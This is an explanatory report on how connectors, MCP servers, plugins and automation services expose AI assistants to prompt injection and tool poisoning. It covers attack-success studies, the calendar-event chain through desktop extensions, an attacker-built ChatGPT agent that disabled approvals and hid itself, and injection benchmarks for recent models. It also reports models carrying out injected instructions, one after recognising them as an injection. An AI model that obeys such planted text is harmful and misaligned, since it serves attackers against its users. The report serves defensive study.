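| Take over a user's account at another service | Plugin and user | 27 |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | Plugin and platform | 6 |
| Attract all requests on a topic | Plugin and plugin | 14 |
| Take requests meant for another plugin | Plugin and plugin | 12 |

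Iqbal and colleagues stress that these cases may have resulted from bugs, careless design or the limits of the plugin system rather than bad intent, so the counts don't measure attacks.

The ChatGPT plugin AMZPRO helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. The plugin's own description included an instruction to always reply in English. While the plugin was switched on, ChatGPT answered in English even when the user wrote in another language and asked about something unrelated. The instruction was probably meant only for product descriptions. A malicious instruction could have affected the whole session in the same way.

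In another case, the researchers switched on two shopping plugins, one from the beauty retailer Tira and one from Jio, an outside service that covered several shops. When they asked to shop at Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio.

Each plugin had one description for the model and another for people, so a developer could describe it differently to each. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but Iqbal and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence and some developers' experience suggesting that OpenAI did not fully enforce its restrictions.

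### How often a poisoned description works

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the largest test covered here. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups for connecting a model to tools. Eleven of the setups were *frameworks*, the code libraries that developers use to build assistants, and the twelfth was OpenAI's plain programming interface.

In each run, the model had access to a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in a folder and gave the model a harmless task. They then checked the model's tool calls and the log of a web server that stood in for the attacker's.

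The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict (22.9%). A run counted as a success if the model made the attacker's call or contacted the attacker's server. The secret arrived in only 255 runs (2.8%). Part of this gap is due to the test setup, because 1,067 of the successful calls went to a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but sent nothing onward. A real attacker running that server would have received the contents of those calls.

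Failure rates varied widely by model. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the call. The scenarios were based on published techniques, so some models may have done well partly because they had seen similar attacks in training.

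Most of the frameworks made little difference on average. With eight of the eleven, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, close to the 25.3% for OpenAI's interface with no framework. None checked descriptions for hidden instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name. This happened to block the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name.

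Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's developer software answered that the application should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, said its library was supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, which Microsoft's documentation treats as trusted.

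Microsoft's answer is reasonable for a program that already runs on the user's computer with full access, since a malicious one could steal files without using a model. The answer is weaker for a remote server with a narrow job. A remote weather service can't open Ruth's email by itself, but a poisoned description might get her assistant to do so.

Huang and colleagues tested finished products rather than frameworks. In November 2025, they connected seven MCP clients to a malicious server and tried four attacks on each.

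| Client | Read private files | Log the user's activity | Create a disguised link | Run a downloaded script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
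| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions before giving them to the model, and the other two checked them only partially. Huang and colleagues rank Cline among the most secure clients, even though it ran the downloaded script when explicitly told to. Some of the blocked attacks are also weak evidence of security, because Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not create the disguised link.

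Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, while Shaikh and Montaruli found that the model mattered most. The two tests are hard to compare because Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same 18 models through bare frameworks with nobody to approve calls. Huang and colleagues tested products that had their own warnings and settings and did not all use the same model. Claude Desktop's good result also came largely from its model refusing to follow the instructions, so it is not clear evidence that the client matters more.

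### How common poisoned tools are

These success rates apply once someone has connected a malicious server. They don't show how many such servers exist, and the two main attempts to find out gave very different answers.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, found 1,899 open-source MCP servers in March 2025. They ran a general security scanner on the code of the 583 servers with at least ten GitHub stars, which users give to projects that interest them. The scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of these servers (7.2%). The most common was a password or access key left in the code, which is careless but does not make the server malicious.

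The study also reports potential tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, but this figure comes from a much smaller sample. Checking for poisoning meant installing and running each server, so the researchers randomly selected 83. The specialised scanner, mcp-scan, worked on 73 of these, and 5.5% of 73 is four servers. With a sample this small, the true share that the scanner would flag could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. A scanner warning also doesn't prove that anyone meant harm.

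*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found no tool poisoning in a much larger sample. The study covers all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and searched it for known patterns, including instructions to hide an action from the user or read credential files first. No server matched the patterns for tool poisoning, which gives an upper bound of 0.027% on the share of servers that match.

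That bound is probably too low. The scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, so it had no descriptions to check in the others. Using 4,238 as the sample size would raise the bound to about 0.09%. The bound also covers only poisoning that uses obvious wording. Shaikh and Montaruli's own pattern scanner missed 25 of their 45 attack scenarios. Kraishan's result is still good evidence that crude poisoning of the kind shown in demonstrations is rare in the public registry.

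Hasan and colleagues describe three malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, that targeted users of the code editor Cursor and stole their credentials. They put the number of victims at more than 4,200, though the news report they cite gives 3,200. These packages were harmful programs that people installed. The account mentions no poisoned description, and an attacker has little need to manipulate the model once someone runs a harmful program.

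### Ordinary change after approval

Connectors usually change because their makers are adding features or fixing problems. Even then, a connector may soon behave differently from how it did when the user approved it.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of the 2,517 connectors the company tracked (37%) changed between mid-May and the end of June 2026. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it has a commercial interest in making them look alarming. Its count also includes changes that don't affect safety, and the others didn't necessarily cause harm.

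Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools. Their makers also rewrote the descriptions of 1,127 tools and changed the inputs accepted by another 664. The changes most likely to matter to users were less common. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools for creating, editing or deleting data, and 12 read-only tools became able to write data.

Dropbox, which stores files, changed in several ways at once.

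| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Listed permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Sends general instructions to the model | No | Yes |

Someone who approved the connector in May may have wanted it to find and save files. By the end of June, it had four tools in OpenAI's category for actions that can delete or overwrite things. These could be useful for tasks such as clearing out duplicates, but they also increase what an attacker could do with an injected instruction. The connector presumably needed some access at the start too, so the zero in the table may mean only that it listed no scopes.

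Many tokens, like Asana's, are broad enough to cover tools that did not exist when the user clicked "Allow". According to PromptArmor, changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. If an existing token does not cover deletion, the service should reject calls to a new deletion tool until the user grants more access.

The last row of the table covers a field that ChatGPT introduced in the spring. It lets a connector add general instructions to the model's context, separate from the connector's tool descriptions. No connector used the field in early May, but 283 did by the end of June. Most used it to help the model work with their tools. The field for the service Aleph's connector, however, included an instruction to send feedback to the connector's maker whenever a tool gave a poor result. PromptArmor warns that this feedback could include sensitive material from the user's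 work.

The directories were growing quickly. Between early May and the end of June, ChatGPT's connectors increased from 1,014 to 1,933 and Claude's from 428 to 535. The number of tools grew faster, from 7,148 to 20,214 for ChatGPT and from 5,905 to 7,750 for Claude. Anthropic's own July figure for Claude's directory was much higher, so the two companies evidently count differently.

PromptArmor's 37% is also hard to interpret precisely. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, more than the two directories' combined total even at the end of June, and does not explain the difference. If some connectors were added partway through, they had less time to change, and the rate for those present from the start would be higher.

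The public MCP registry is similarly unstable, by Kraishan's count. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% changed their description, software packages or internet address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an assistant can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

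Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious finding in the security scan. Kraishan suggests that both may come from careless development, so the link does not mean that the changes caused the weaknesses.

### A second AI service behind the connector

A tool can also pass data to companies the user has never heard of. Suppose Ruth asks Claude what a colleague said about a budget in a recorded meeting. Claude calls the meeting app's search tool, and the app may use another company's language model to answer.

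PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviews all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory. PromptArmor judges that 189 of them (39%) have at least one tool that is very likely to call a second AI service. They have 386 such tools, about 5% of the 7,517 in the directory. These counts are based on estimates of what each tool does, and PromptArmor does not report having traced any data.

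In the connector for Box, a file-storage service, five of the 20 tools appear to use AI, including one that answers questions about a document. Zoom's meeting search may pass a query to any of 12 outside companies and use one of ten families of models. Other tools that appear to use AI create images, transcribe speech or remove the background from a photograph.

In many of these cases the app's company already has the user's files, and its own AI features may process them whether or not Claude is involved. The connector adds a request that Claude writes, which can contain details from the user's email or notes. The second service may keep that request longer than Anthropic would or process it in another country. The app's company can also switch models without changing the tool's name or description.

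### Extensions with the user's full rights

Anthropic lets people install local MCP servers in Claude's desktop app as *desktop extensions*. In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that these extensions run without a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and programs software can reach. An extension therefore has the same rights on the computer as the person who installed it. Browsers, by comparison, normally limit what their extensions can do.

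LayerX demonstrated an attack that began with instructions in a calendar event. When the user asked Claude to check recent events and take care of them, Claude read the event through one extension, followed the instructions, and used another extension to run code on the computer. Neither extension had to be malicious. Anthropic declined to fix the problem because it fell outside the company's *threat model*, the set of attacks that a product's designers try to prevent. The company said that users choose which local servers to install and what to let them do.

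Users do make that choice, but one extension at a time. Someone might reasonably install one extension to read a calendar and another to run commands without realising that the assistant can carry text from the first to the second. A sandbox would limit the damage, but an extension for running commands or managing files would still need a lot of access.

Hasan and colleagues found similar cases while setting up servers for their study. A server for Apple's Notes app needed access to a Mac's whole disk just to reach the notes database. Another server, for the game-development program Godot, was set to approve some sensitive operations automatically. The mcp-scan tool flagged neither, because it reads tool descriptions rather than source code.

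### What review, pinning and signatures can catch

A directory can examine a connector before listing it, and software can then check for changes. *Pinning* means storing a fingerprint of the approved description and schema, then comparing it with what the server sends later. A *signed description* has a cryptographic signature that shows who published it and whether anyone has altered it since.

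| Problem | Directory review | Pinned description | Signed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned from the start | Sometimes catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Maker changes the description later | Catches it only if reviewers look again | Catches it | Misses it if the maker signs the new version |
| Someone without the maker's key changes it | Catches it only if reviewers look again | Catches it | Catches it |
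| Program changes but the description doesn't | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Instructions arrive in a tool's result | Usually misses them | Misses them | Misses them |

Automated review catches only some poisoned descriptions. The scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It flagged 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, along with 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool for a good reason. The scanner missed attacks that were written in another language, phrased as company policy or delivered in a tool's output.

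A listing or a badge is therefore weak evidence of safety. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 MCP servers, concludes that neither verification badges nor popularity reliably indicates security. Verified servers had nearly as many security issues on average as unverified ones. In Kraishan's study too, a server's star count was a poor guide to whether it had problems. Who maintains the server may matter more. Hasan and colleagues' general scanner found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that companies had built for their own products, although it did not check for poisoned descriptions.

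Pinning works best for local servers, because the user can keep a particular version of the program as well as its description, but an old version does not receive security fixes. A remote server's maker can replace the program at any time, and the assistant cannot check it. Kraishan recommends that assistants also remember a server's host and tell the user if the host changes. The registry can't help much with tool descriptions because it does not record them.

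Huang and colleagues recommend signed tool definitions that cannot change without a new registration. This would help if someone altered a description on its way to the user or broke into a directory. It would not protect against a dishonest maker or an attacker who had stolen the maker's signing key. A signature would also not have prevented AMZPRO's instruction to answer in English, since the plugin's own maker wrote it.

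Pinning could also produce more alerts than people will read. At the rate PromptArmor measured, someone with five connectors, like Ruth, would see about two of them change every six weeks. If every change led to the same warning, she would probably start approving changes without looking. A rule of asking for approval again only when a read-only connector gains the power to write would have affected 21 of the 2,517 connectors. But that rule would have missed Dropbox, which could already write when the study began.

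## What changes when an automation service runs the model?

The connector for Ruth's automation service is the hardest of her five to review, because what it can do depends on which other apps she has linked to the service. While Ruth is chatting with her assistant, the assistant can call the service as a tool. The service can also call a model as one step of a routine, perhaps while she is asleep.

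### One connector to thousands of apps

Zapier offers assistants a single MCP connection to more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions, such as sending a message or updating a record. Its 2023 plugin, which Rehberger's web page used to reach a user's email, was an early version of the same idea.

When a user signs in, Zapier checks which apps they have already linked to their account and switches on actions for those apps. The user may have linked some of them years earlier for a single routine.

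Suppose Ruth linked her team chat to Zapier so that a routine could post her completed tasks there. If posting messages is one of the actions Zapier switches on for her assistant, the assistant can now post anything in that chat. The chat provider has no reason to ask for her consent again, because Zapier already has a token. The IFTTT study found that such tokens often allowed more than the routines needed, and an assistant could use some of that extra access.

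Instead of loading thousands of tool definitions, the assistant gets 14 general tools, which it uses to find, enable and run an action that suits the request. This keeps the model's input short but makes pinning the definitions less useful, since they can stay the same while the assistant uses the tools to enable new actions. According to Zapier, users can switch off individual actions, and administrators can see changes to servers and tools in a log.

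Developers who write their own programs can connect with a long-lived token, which Zapier warns them never to distribute.

n8n, an automation service that people can run on their own servers, has a narrower default. According to n8n, the user first turns on MCP for the whole installation and then enables each *workflow*, n8n's word for a routine, separately. Ruth could enable one workflow that adds a task and nothing else. An assistant that started it could then cause only the steps she had built into it.

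However, she couldn't offer that workflow to Claude and withhold it from ChatGPT, because every connected assistant sees every enabled workflow. Since version 2.13.0, assistants can also build and edit workflows through MCP, so a workflow's fixed steps limit them much less.

### When an email starts the run

An injection against Ruth's assistant usually can't take effect until she asks for something, such as a summary of her mail. If a routine runs the model, the stranger's email can start the run without any request from her. The automation service already has the credentials it needs, and Ruth has no chat in which she might notice something odd.

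*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a public n8n template of this type. The template checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes and has a model sort new messages into categories such as high priority, inquiry and billing. A model then writes a reply suited to the category, and the workflow saves it as a draft.

Suppose Ruth builds a similar routine that creates a task and sends a reply without waiting for her.

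| Step | What Ruth fixes in advance | What the sender can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| A new email starts the run | Which inbox the service checks | When the routine runs, and what text the model reads |
| A model classifies the email | Four permitted labels: enquiry, invoice, urgent and other | Which label the email gets |
| A rule chooses what to do next | The actions for each label | Nothing except through the label |
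| The service creates a task | The list and the wording, such as "Answer an enquiry" | Whether a task appears, and which one |
| The service sends a reply | A standard text, sent only to the original sender | Whether a reply goes out |

The stranger's text enters at the first step, and the model reads it at the second. The false caterer's email may contain an instruction to look up other messages and send them on, but the model has no tool for doing so. The rule also rejects any output that isn't one of the four labels. Even if the email fully controls the model's output, the caterer can cause only a wrong label, an unnecessary task and a standard reply.

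A wrong label can still matter. Ruth might pay a false invoice sooner because the routine marked it as urgent. The caterer could also send a thousand emails and fill her task list. But Ruth can work out these consequences before she switches the routine on, even if she doesn't know how well the model resists injection.

Small improvements to the routine can remove this protection. If Ruth has it copy the email's subject line into the task, as her routine for starred emails does, her assistant may later read the stranger's text there while it has access to all her other connectors.

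Letting the model write the reply creates a more direct problem. Even if replies go only to the original sender, an attacker who sent the email will receive the reply. How much the attacker can learn depends on what the model can read. A model that sees only the incoming email and some general instructions can reveal little. If Ruth adds her calendar so that the replies can suggest a time, the attacker may be able to get her appointments. If she gives the model a tool for searching her mailbox, the model's step in the automation has all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself.

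If the service saves the reply as a draft, as the n8n template does, the reply goes out only when Ruth sends it. She would then have to read the drafts carefully, and people who approve many similar messages tend to stop doing that.

### What public workflows allow

Ruth's routine is invented, but Tang and colleagues studied real designs. They collected public n8n templates that use a language model, removed duplicates and templates without meaningful logic, and kept 6,003. The most common main task was generating text (31.12% of workflows), followed by extracting information (18.34%). Classification was the main task in 9.68%.

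n8n can export each workflow as a file that lists its steps and the connections between them. The researchers wrote a program that found each model step in these files and followed the connections forward, for up to six steps. It checked whether the model's output could reach a step that acts on an outside service, such as sending an email or writing to a database. It also recorded whether the path went through a rule or format check, or through a person's approval.

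| Path from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through a rule, format check or similar step, but no detected human approval | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct, with no detected check | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Through a detected human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step that the program could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

In 4,101 workflows (68.32%), the model's output can reach an outside action without any detected human approval. Of the 4,268 workflows where the output can reach an outside action, 167 (about 3.9%) have a detected approval step.

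The program labeled a whole workflow as having human approval if any one of its paths included an approval step, so some of the 167 may have other paths that skip it. The program also required explicit evidence of approval, such as a dedicated approval step or the phrase "wait for approval", so it may have missed approvals that people had described differently. The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the program had traced their paths correctly.

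The 68.32% doesn't measure how many workflows an attacker could exploit. Writing to the user's own database counts as an outside action, and saving a draft in Gmail probably does too. The researchers also followed paths only forward from the model, so the figure doesn't show how many workflows feed the model text from strangers. A workflow that summarises the owner's notes and emails the summary to the owner would count the same as Ruth's routine.

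Public templates may also differ from the workflows people actually run. Many are tutorials or demonstrations, and users can add an approval step after copying one. The files show how the steps connect but not what happens during a run, such as whether a format check stops a bad output. The study is good evidence that public templates rarely include human approval, but weaker evidence about private workflows.

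Only 684 of the 6,003 workflows had error handling that the researchers could link to a model's output, and most of it was simple settings, such as retrying a step or continuing after an error. These settings help when a connection fails, but they wouldn't detect an attack that produced a well-formed answer.

Some of these designs are open to attack in practice. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could hijack eight n8n templates and two official n8n components. The researchers reported the problems to the vendors.

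### The automation service as a target

An attacker can also target the automation service itself, which stores credentials for the apps it connects, as Drift did for its customers. Cyera, a security company, gave the example of a business with more than 10,000 employees and one shared n8n server. Anyone who broke into that server could get login tokens, database connections and access to cloud storage.

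Cyera found a flaw in n8n that could be exploited without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* explains that an attacker could use certain workflows based on web forms to access files on the server, and possibly use those files to take control of it. Cyera estimated that 100,000 servers might be exposed. It reported the flaw on November 9, 2025, and n8n fixed it nine days later.

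By January 12, 2026, someone had published a demonstration that combined this flaw with another one to run commands on a server without logging in, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). Exploiting the other flaw normally required an account, and n8n had patched it in December. That second flaw later became the clearest case of real attacks on n8n. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on March 11, according to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports that CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to install the patch.

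Pillar Security found two more flaws that let any logged-in user take control of an n8n server and steal every credential stored there. The flaws affected n8n's own cloud service and servers that customers ran themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover* reports that researchers bypassed the first patch within 24 hours. A version released in January 2026 fixed both flaws.

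n8n announced further vulnerabilities during the year. Those listed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *n8n security advisory (AV26-379)* (2026) on April 22 included flaws in how n8n registers MCP clients and in its own MCP login software. The agency issued another notice, *n8n security advisory (AV26-880)* (2026), on September 3.

People who run n8n themselves also have to install patches. In The Hacker News' *Leaked n8n API Tokens Exposed Live Instances to Credential Theft* (2026), the security company GitGuardian reported that 58% of the n8n installations it scanned were running a version with a known flaw on March 31, 2026. It also described searching GitHub for n8n access tokens that people had published there, apparently by mistake.

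The published tokens belonged to 1,255 server addresses. GitGuardian could reach 896 of those servers, and 321 (36%) accepted at least one of the tokens. Many of the tokens seemed to belong to owners or administrators, and older ones often had no expiry date. Of 372 published tokens for n8n's MCP connection, only seven still worked. The 36% applies to reachable servers whose tokens had leaked, so the share of all n8n servers that would accept a leaked token must be much lower.

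Attackers have also exploited flaws in similar tools. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Langflow, which people use to build model workflows, by September 2026. On October 30, researchers detected an attack on the automation tool Node-RED, according to *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (Help Net Security, 2026).

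Zapier runs its service on its own servers, so Ruth would have no patches to install, but a mistake there can affect all of Zapier's customers at once. In February 2025, an intruder entered some of Zapier's code repositories because of a faulty two-factor login setting on an employee's account. TechRadar's *Zapier tells customers their data may have been accessed* reports that Zapier found customer information that staff had copied there for debugging. The security company Wiz says this information may have included readable login tokens. Zapier's databases and production systems were not affected.

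On November 24, 2025, Zapier learned that someone had tampered with software packages that developers use to build its integrations. Zapier removed the core packages in under five hours and found no sign of lost data. Ordinary users did not have to do anything.

Researchers at Token Security found a more serious problem, which they reported to Zapier in February 2026. Starting with only a free Zapier account, they combined five weaknesses and gained the ability to change code that runs in every logged-in user's browser. CyberScoop's *Zapier fixes bug chain that researchers say risked widespread account takeover* explains that an attacker could then have created or altered automations and used the apps each person had connected.

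The attacker could not have taken the passwords or tokens for those apps, which stayed on Zapier's servers. Ruth's email would still have had little protection, because Zapier would have sent the attacker's requests with her token. The researchers confirmed that they had the necessary access but did not change the code. Zapier fixed the weaknesses within three weeks, paid a $3,000 reward and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

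### An agent built by an attacker

In July 2026, Zenity reported a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker create an unattended agent in someone else's account. The flaw was in the builder for Workspace Agents, which employees can connect to their work apps. According to The Decoder, a user normally picks a template, writes instructions, connects tools, reviews the sharing settings and tests the agent before publishing it.

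Zenity found that a link to ChatGPT could include text that the agent builder would follow as if the employee had typed it. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, the employee had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have already authorised at least one connector. Clicking the link was then enough for the builder to create an agent, connect it to the employee's apps, turn off its approval prompts and publish it. No new consent page appeared because the employee had authorised the apps earlier.

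The agent ran on a schedule and took new instructions from the attacker's emails, as often as every five minutes, according to The Decoder. It could use whatever the employee had connected, including email, calendars, cloud storage, Slack and Teams. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) reports that in tests such an agent collected sensitive files and login details, and impersonated the employee. It could also send colleagues phishing messages that created more agents.

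Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 4, and OpenAI fixed it within four days by removing the feature that let a link supply these instructions.

This attack was harder for a model to detect than the caterer's email. An assistant reading that email can compare the stranger's text with Ruth's request. The forged agent had no request from the employee to check the emails against. It had standing instructions written by the attacker, and the emails matched them. The model in the builder might have refused to create a suspicious agent, but the underlying mistake was in ordinary software, because ChatGPT did not check that the employee had meant to start building an agent. Similarly, a client that doesn't use OAuth's state value may complete a login that the user did not start.

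Closing the chat or deleting the original message would not have removed the agent. To remove it, the employee or an administrator would have had to find it, and the attacker's instructions included ways to hide it.

### Fixed steps or a free-running agent

To handle her email, Ruth could use a routine with fixed steps or an agent that chooses its own steps and tools. Either can run with or without someone watching.

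| | Ruth is watching | Nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed steps** | She starts a routine and checks the result | An incoming email starts her sorting routine |
| **The model chooses the steps** | She asks her assistant to move a meeting | A scheduled agent handles her inbox |

The safety case for fixed steps is that Ruth can examine them before they run. In her five-step routine, a stranger can't add a recipient or make the model search her mailbox, however persuasive the email is. Zapier makes a similar case for its routines, which call a model only where a task needs judgement and otherwise run the same steps every time. It adds that they produce a record of each run and can include human approval. Zapier sells both these routines and free-running agents, so it has less reason than most vendors to favour one over the other.

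Fixed steps can also repeat a mistake every time an email arrives, and they can check only for problems their author anticipated. Tang and colleagues describe an n8n workflow that uses Claude to extract invoice details. Later steps repair badly formatted output, look for duplicates and compare the invoice with existing records. If the result is ambiguous, the workflow sends it to a person to decide. These precautions don't fully check the extracted details against the original invoice, so a plausible wrong amount could get through.

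A free-running agent could handle some unexpected cases better. It might notice that a supplier's bank details differ from those on earlier invoices, look up the old correspondence and ask Ruth before doing anything. If she gave it the task herself, she would also be there to answer and might notice a strange result. The agent's advantage depends on the model recognising that it is being deceived. If it doesn't, its access to old correspondence would help an attacker.

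An agent that works without Ruth loses much of this advantage, because she may not see its question until after it has acted. Zapier sells such agents and describes them as teammates that work independently across thousands of apps. A routine with fixed steps has a stronger safety case for handling email from strangers, provided its model returns only a label or another tightly limited answer.

Ruth can't tell from the product's name which of the two she has. n8n workflows can include an "AI Agent" step, in which a model chooses among tools while the steps around it stay fixed. Tang and colleagues recorded 8,849 combinations of AI components in their templates, and at least 19% of these combinations included tools. Before switching on a template that reads her email, Ruth would need to check whether its model can call tools and what those tools can access.

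## How often do injected instructions succeed?

Chance partly determines whether the false caterer's email works on Ruth's assistant. A model may ignore one wording of an instruction and follow another. Researchers therefore measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an assistant does what the attacker wanted.

### How researchers build a test

Testers create a fake account, for example an inbox and a calendar filled with invented messages and events. They ask the assistant to do an ordinary task, such as moving a meeting, and hide an instruction in text it has to read for the task, such as the event's description. A program then checks the tool calls and records whether the assistant moved the meeting and whether it carried out the hidden instruction.

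Attack success and task completion rates can each mislead on their own. An assistant that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested one defence that cut attack success to 1.3%, but models using it completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks even when not under attack. An assistant can also complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so a high task completion rate doesn't rule out successful attacks.

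Two benchmarks from 2024 show how this design developed. InjecAgent tested single tool calls. AgentDojo used simulated environments with multi-step tasks and scored the task and the attack separately. Zhang and colleagues do the same. Two people reviewed each of their 111 draft cases, and the team kept 90 and revised or discarded the rest. They also ran every task without an attack to confirm it was possible. A program checked exact details such as amounts and recipients, while a language model judged free text such as email bodies. Human reviewers agreed with these automatic scores 97.2% of the time.

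The rate also depends on what testers count as a success. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test of poisoned tools, most of the attacks counted as successes never delivered the planted secret.

### Where recent models stand

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, has built a benchmark with the British and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked well across different models. The attacks are designed to make an assistant do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

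Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, reports results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, uses 1,810 attacks from the same competition rounds. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Protections during the test |
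|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | General filters, but none specific to injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Same |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Same |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | Safeguards on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Whatever the public version includes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | – |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison fell between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts.

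The success rate also depends on the type of task. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when controlling a computer through the screen, 0.3% when coding and 0.0% when calling tools. Ruth's assistant does work closest to calling tools, so the lowest rate is the most relevant to her.

The table's ranking is less certain than it looks. Competitors often tailor attacks to the models they are given, so models used in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic left such models out of its comparison for this reason. Newer models have also appeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors on November 9, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists Gemini 4 Argon.

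Comparisons outside this benchmark are even harder. In June 2026, the technology site VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that the developers used different injection tests or different kinds of document.

### Training models to resist

Developers have reduced these rates partly through *adversarial training*, in which a model practises against attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play and rewarded for finding attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The assistant's model learns to resist these attacks while still completing the user's task, which keeps it from learning to ignore everything it reads.

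In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the average attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction, had already fallen to about 0.05% with Sol. Models are apparently better at refusing a user who breaks the rules than at recognising an instruction that doesn't belong in a document.

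GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and these tests, so Astra may do better on them than it would against an unfamiliar attacker. Gray Swan's benchmark is more independent and also shows a large improvement, with an attack success rate of 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.21% because the benchmark allows 15 attempts.

In another of OpenAI's tests, a model doing a browsing task found a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. The testers had repeatedly revised the setup to make models more likely to follow the instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, while Astra never did.

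Google likewise says that training on adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5's resistance to injected instructions. It combines this training with separate models that look for malicious instructions and with limits in the surrounding software.

### Why fixed tests understate the risk

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every model, so developers can learn from the attacks, and after a while nearly every new model passes. OpenAI used to test its models on known attacks hidden in the output of connectors and other tools. It has retired this test because recent models do so well on it. A high score on such a test shows that old attacks have stopped working, but a real attacker can write new ones.

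Even adding attacks of the same general kind can change the results. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the results in Anthropic's card covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. In the September test, Anthropic's software could also pass some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this did not make the attacks more successful.

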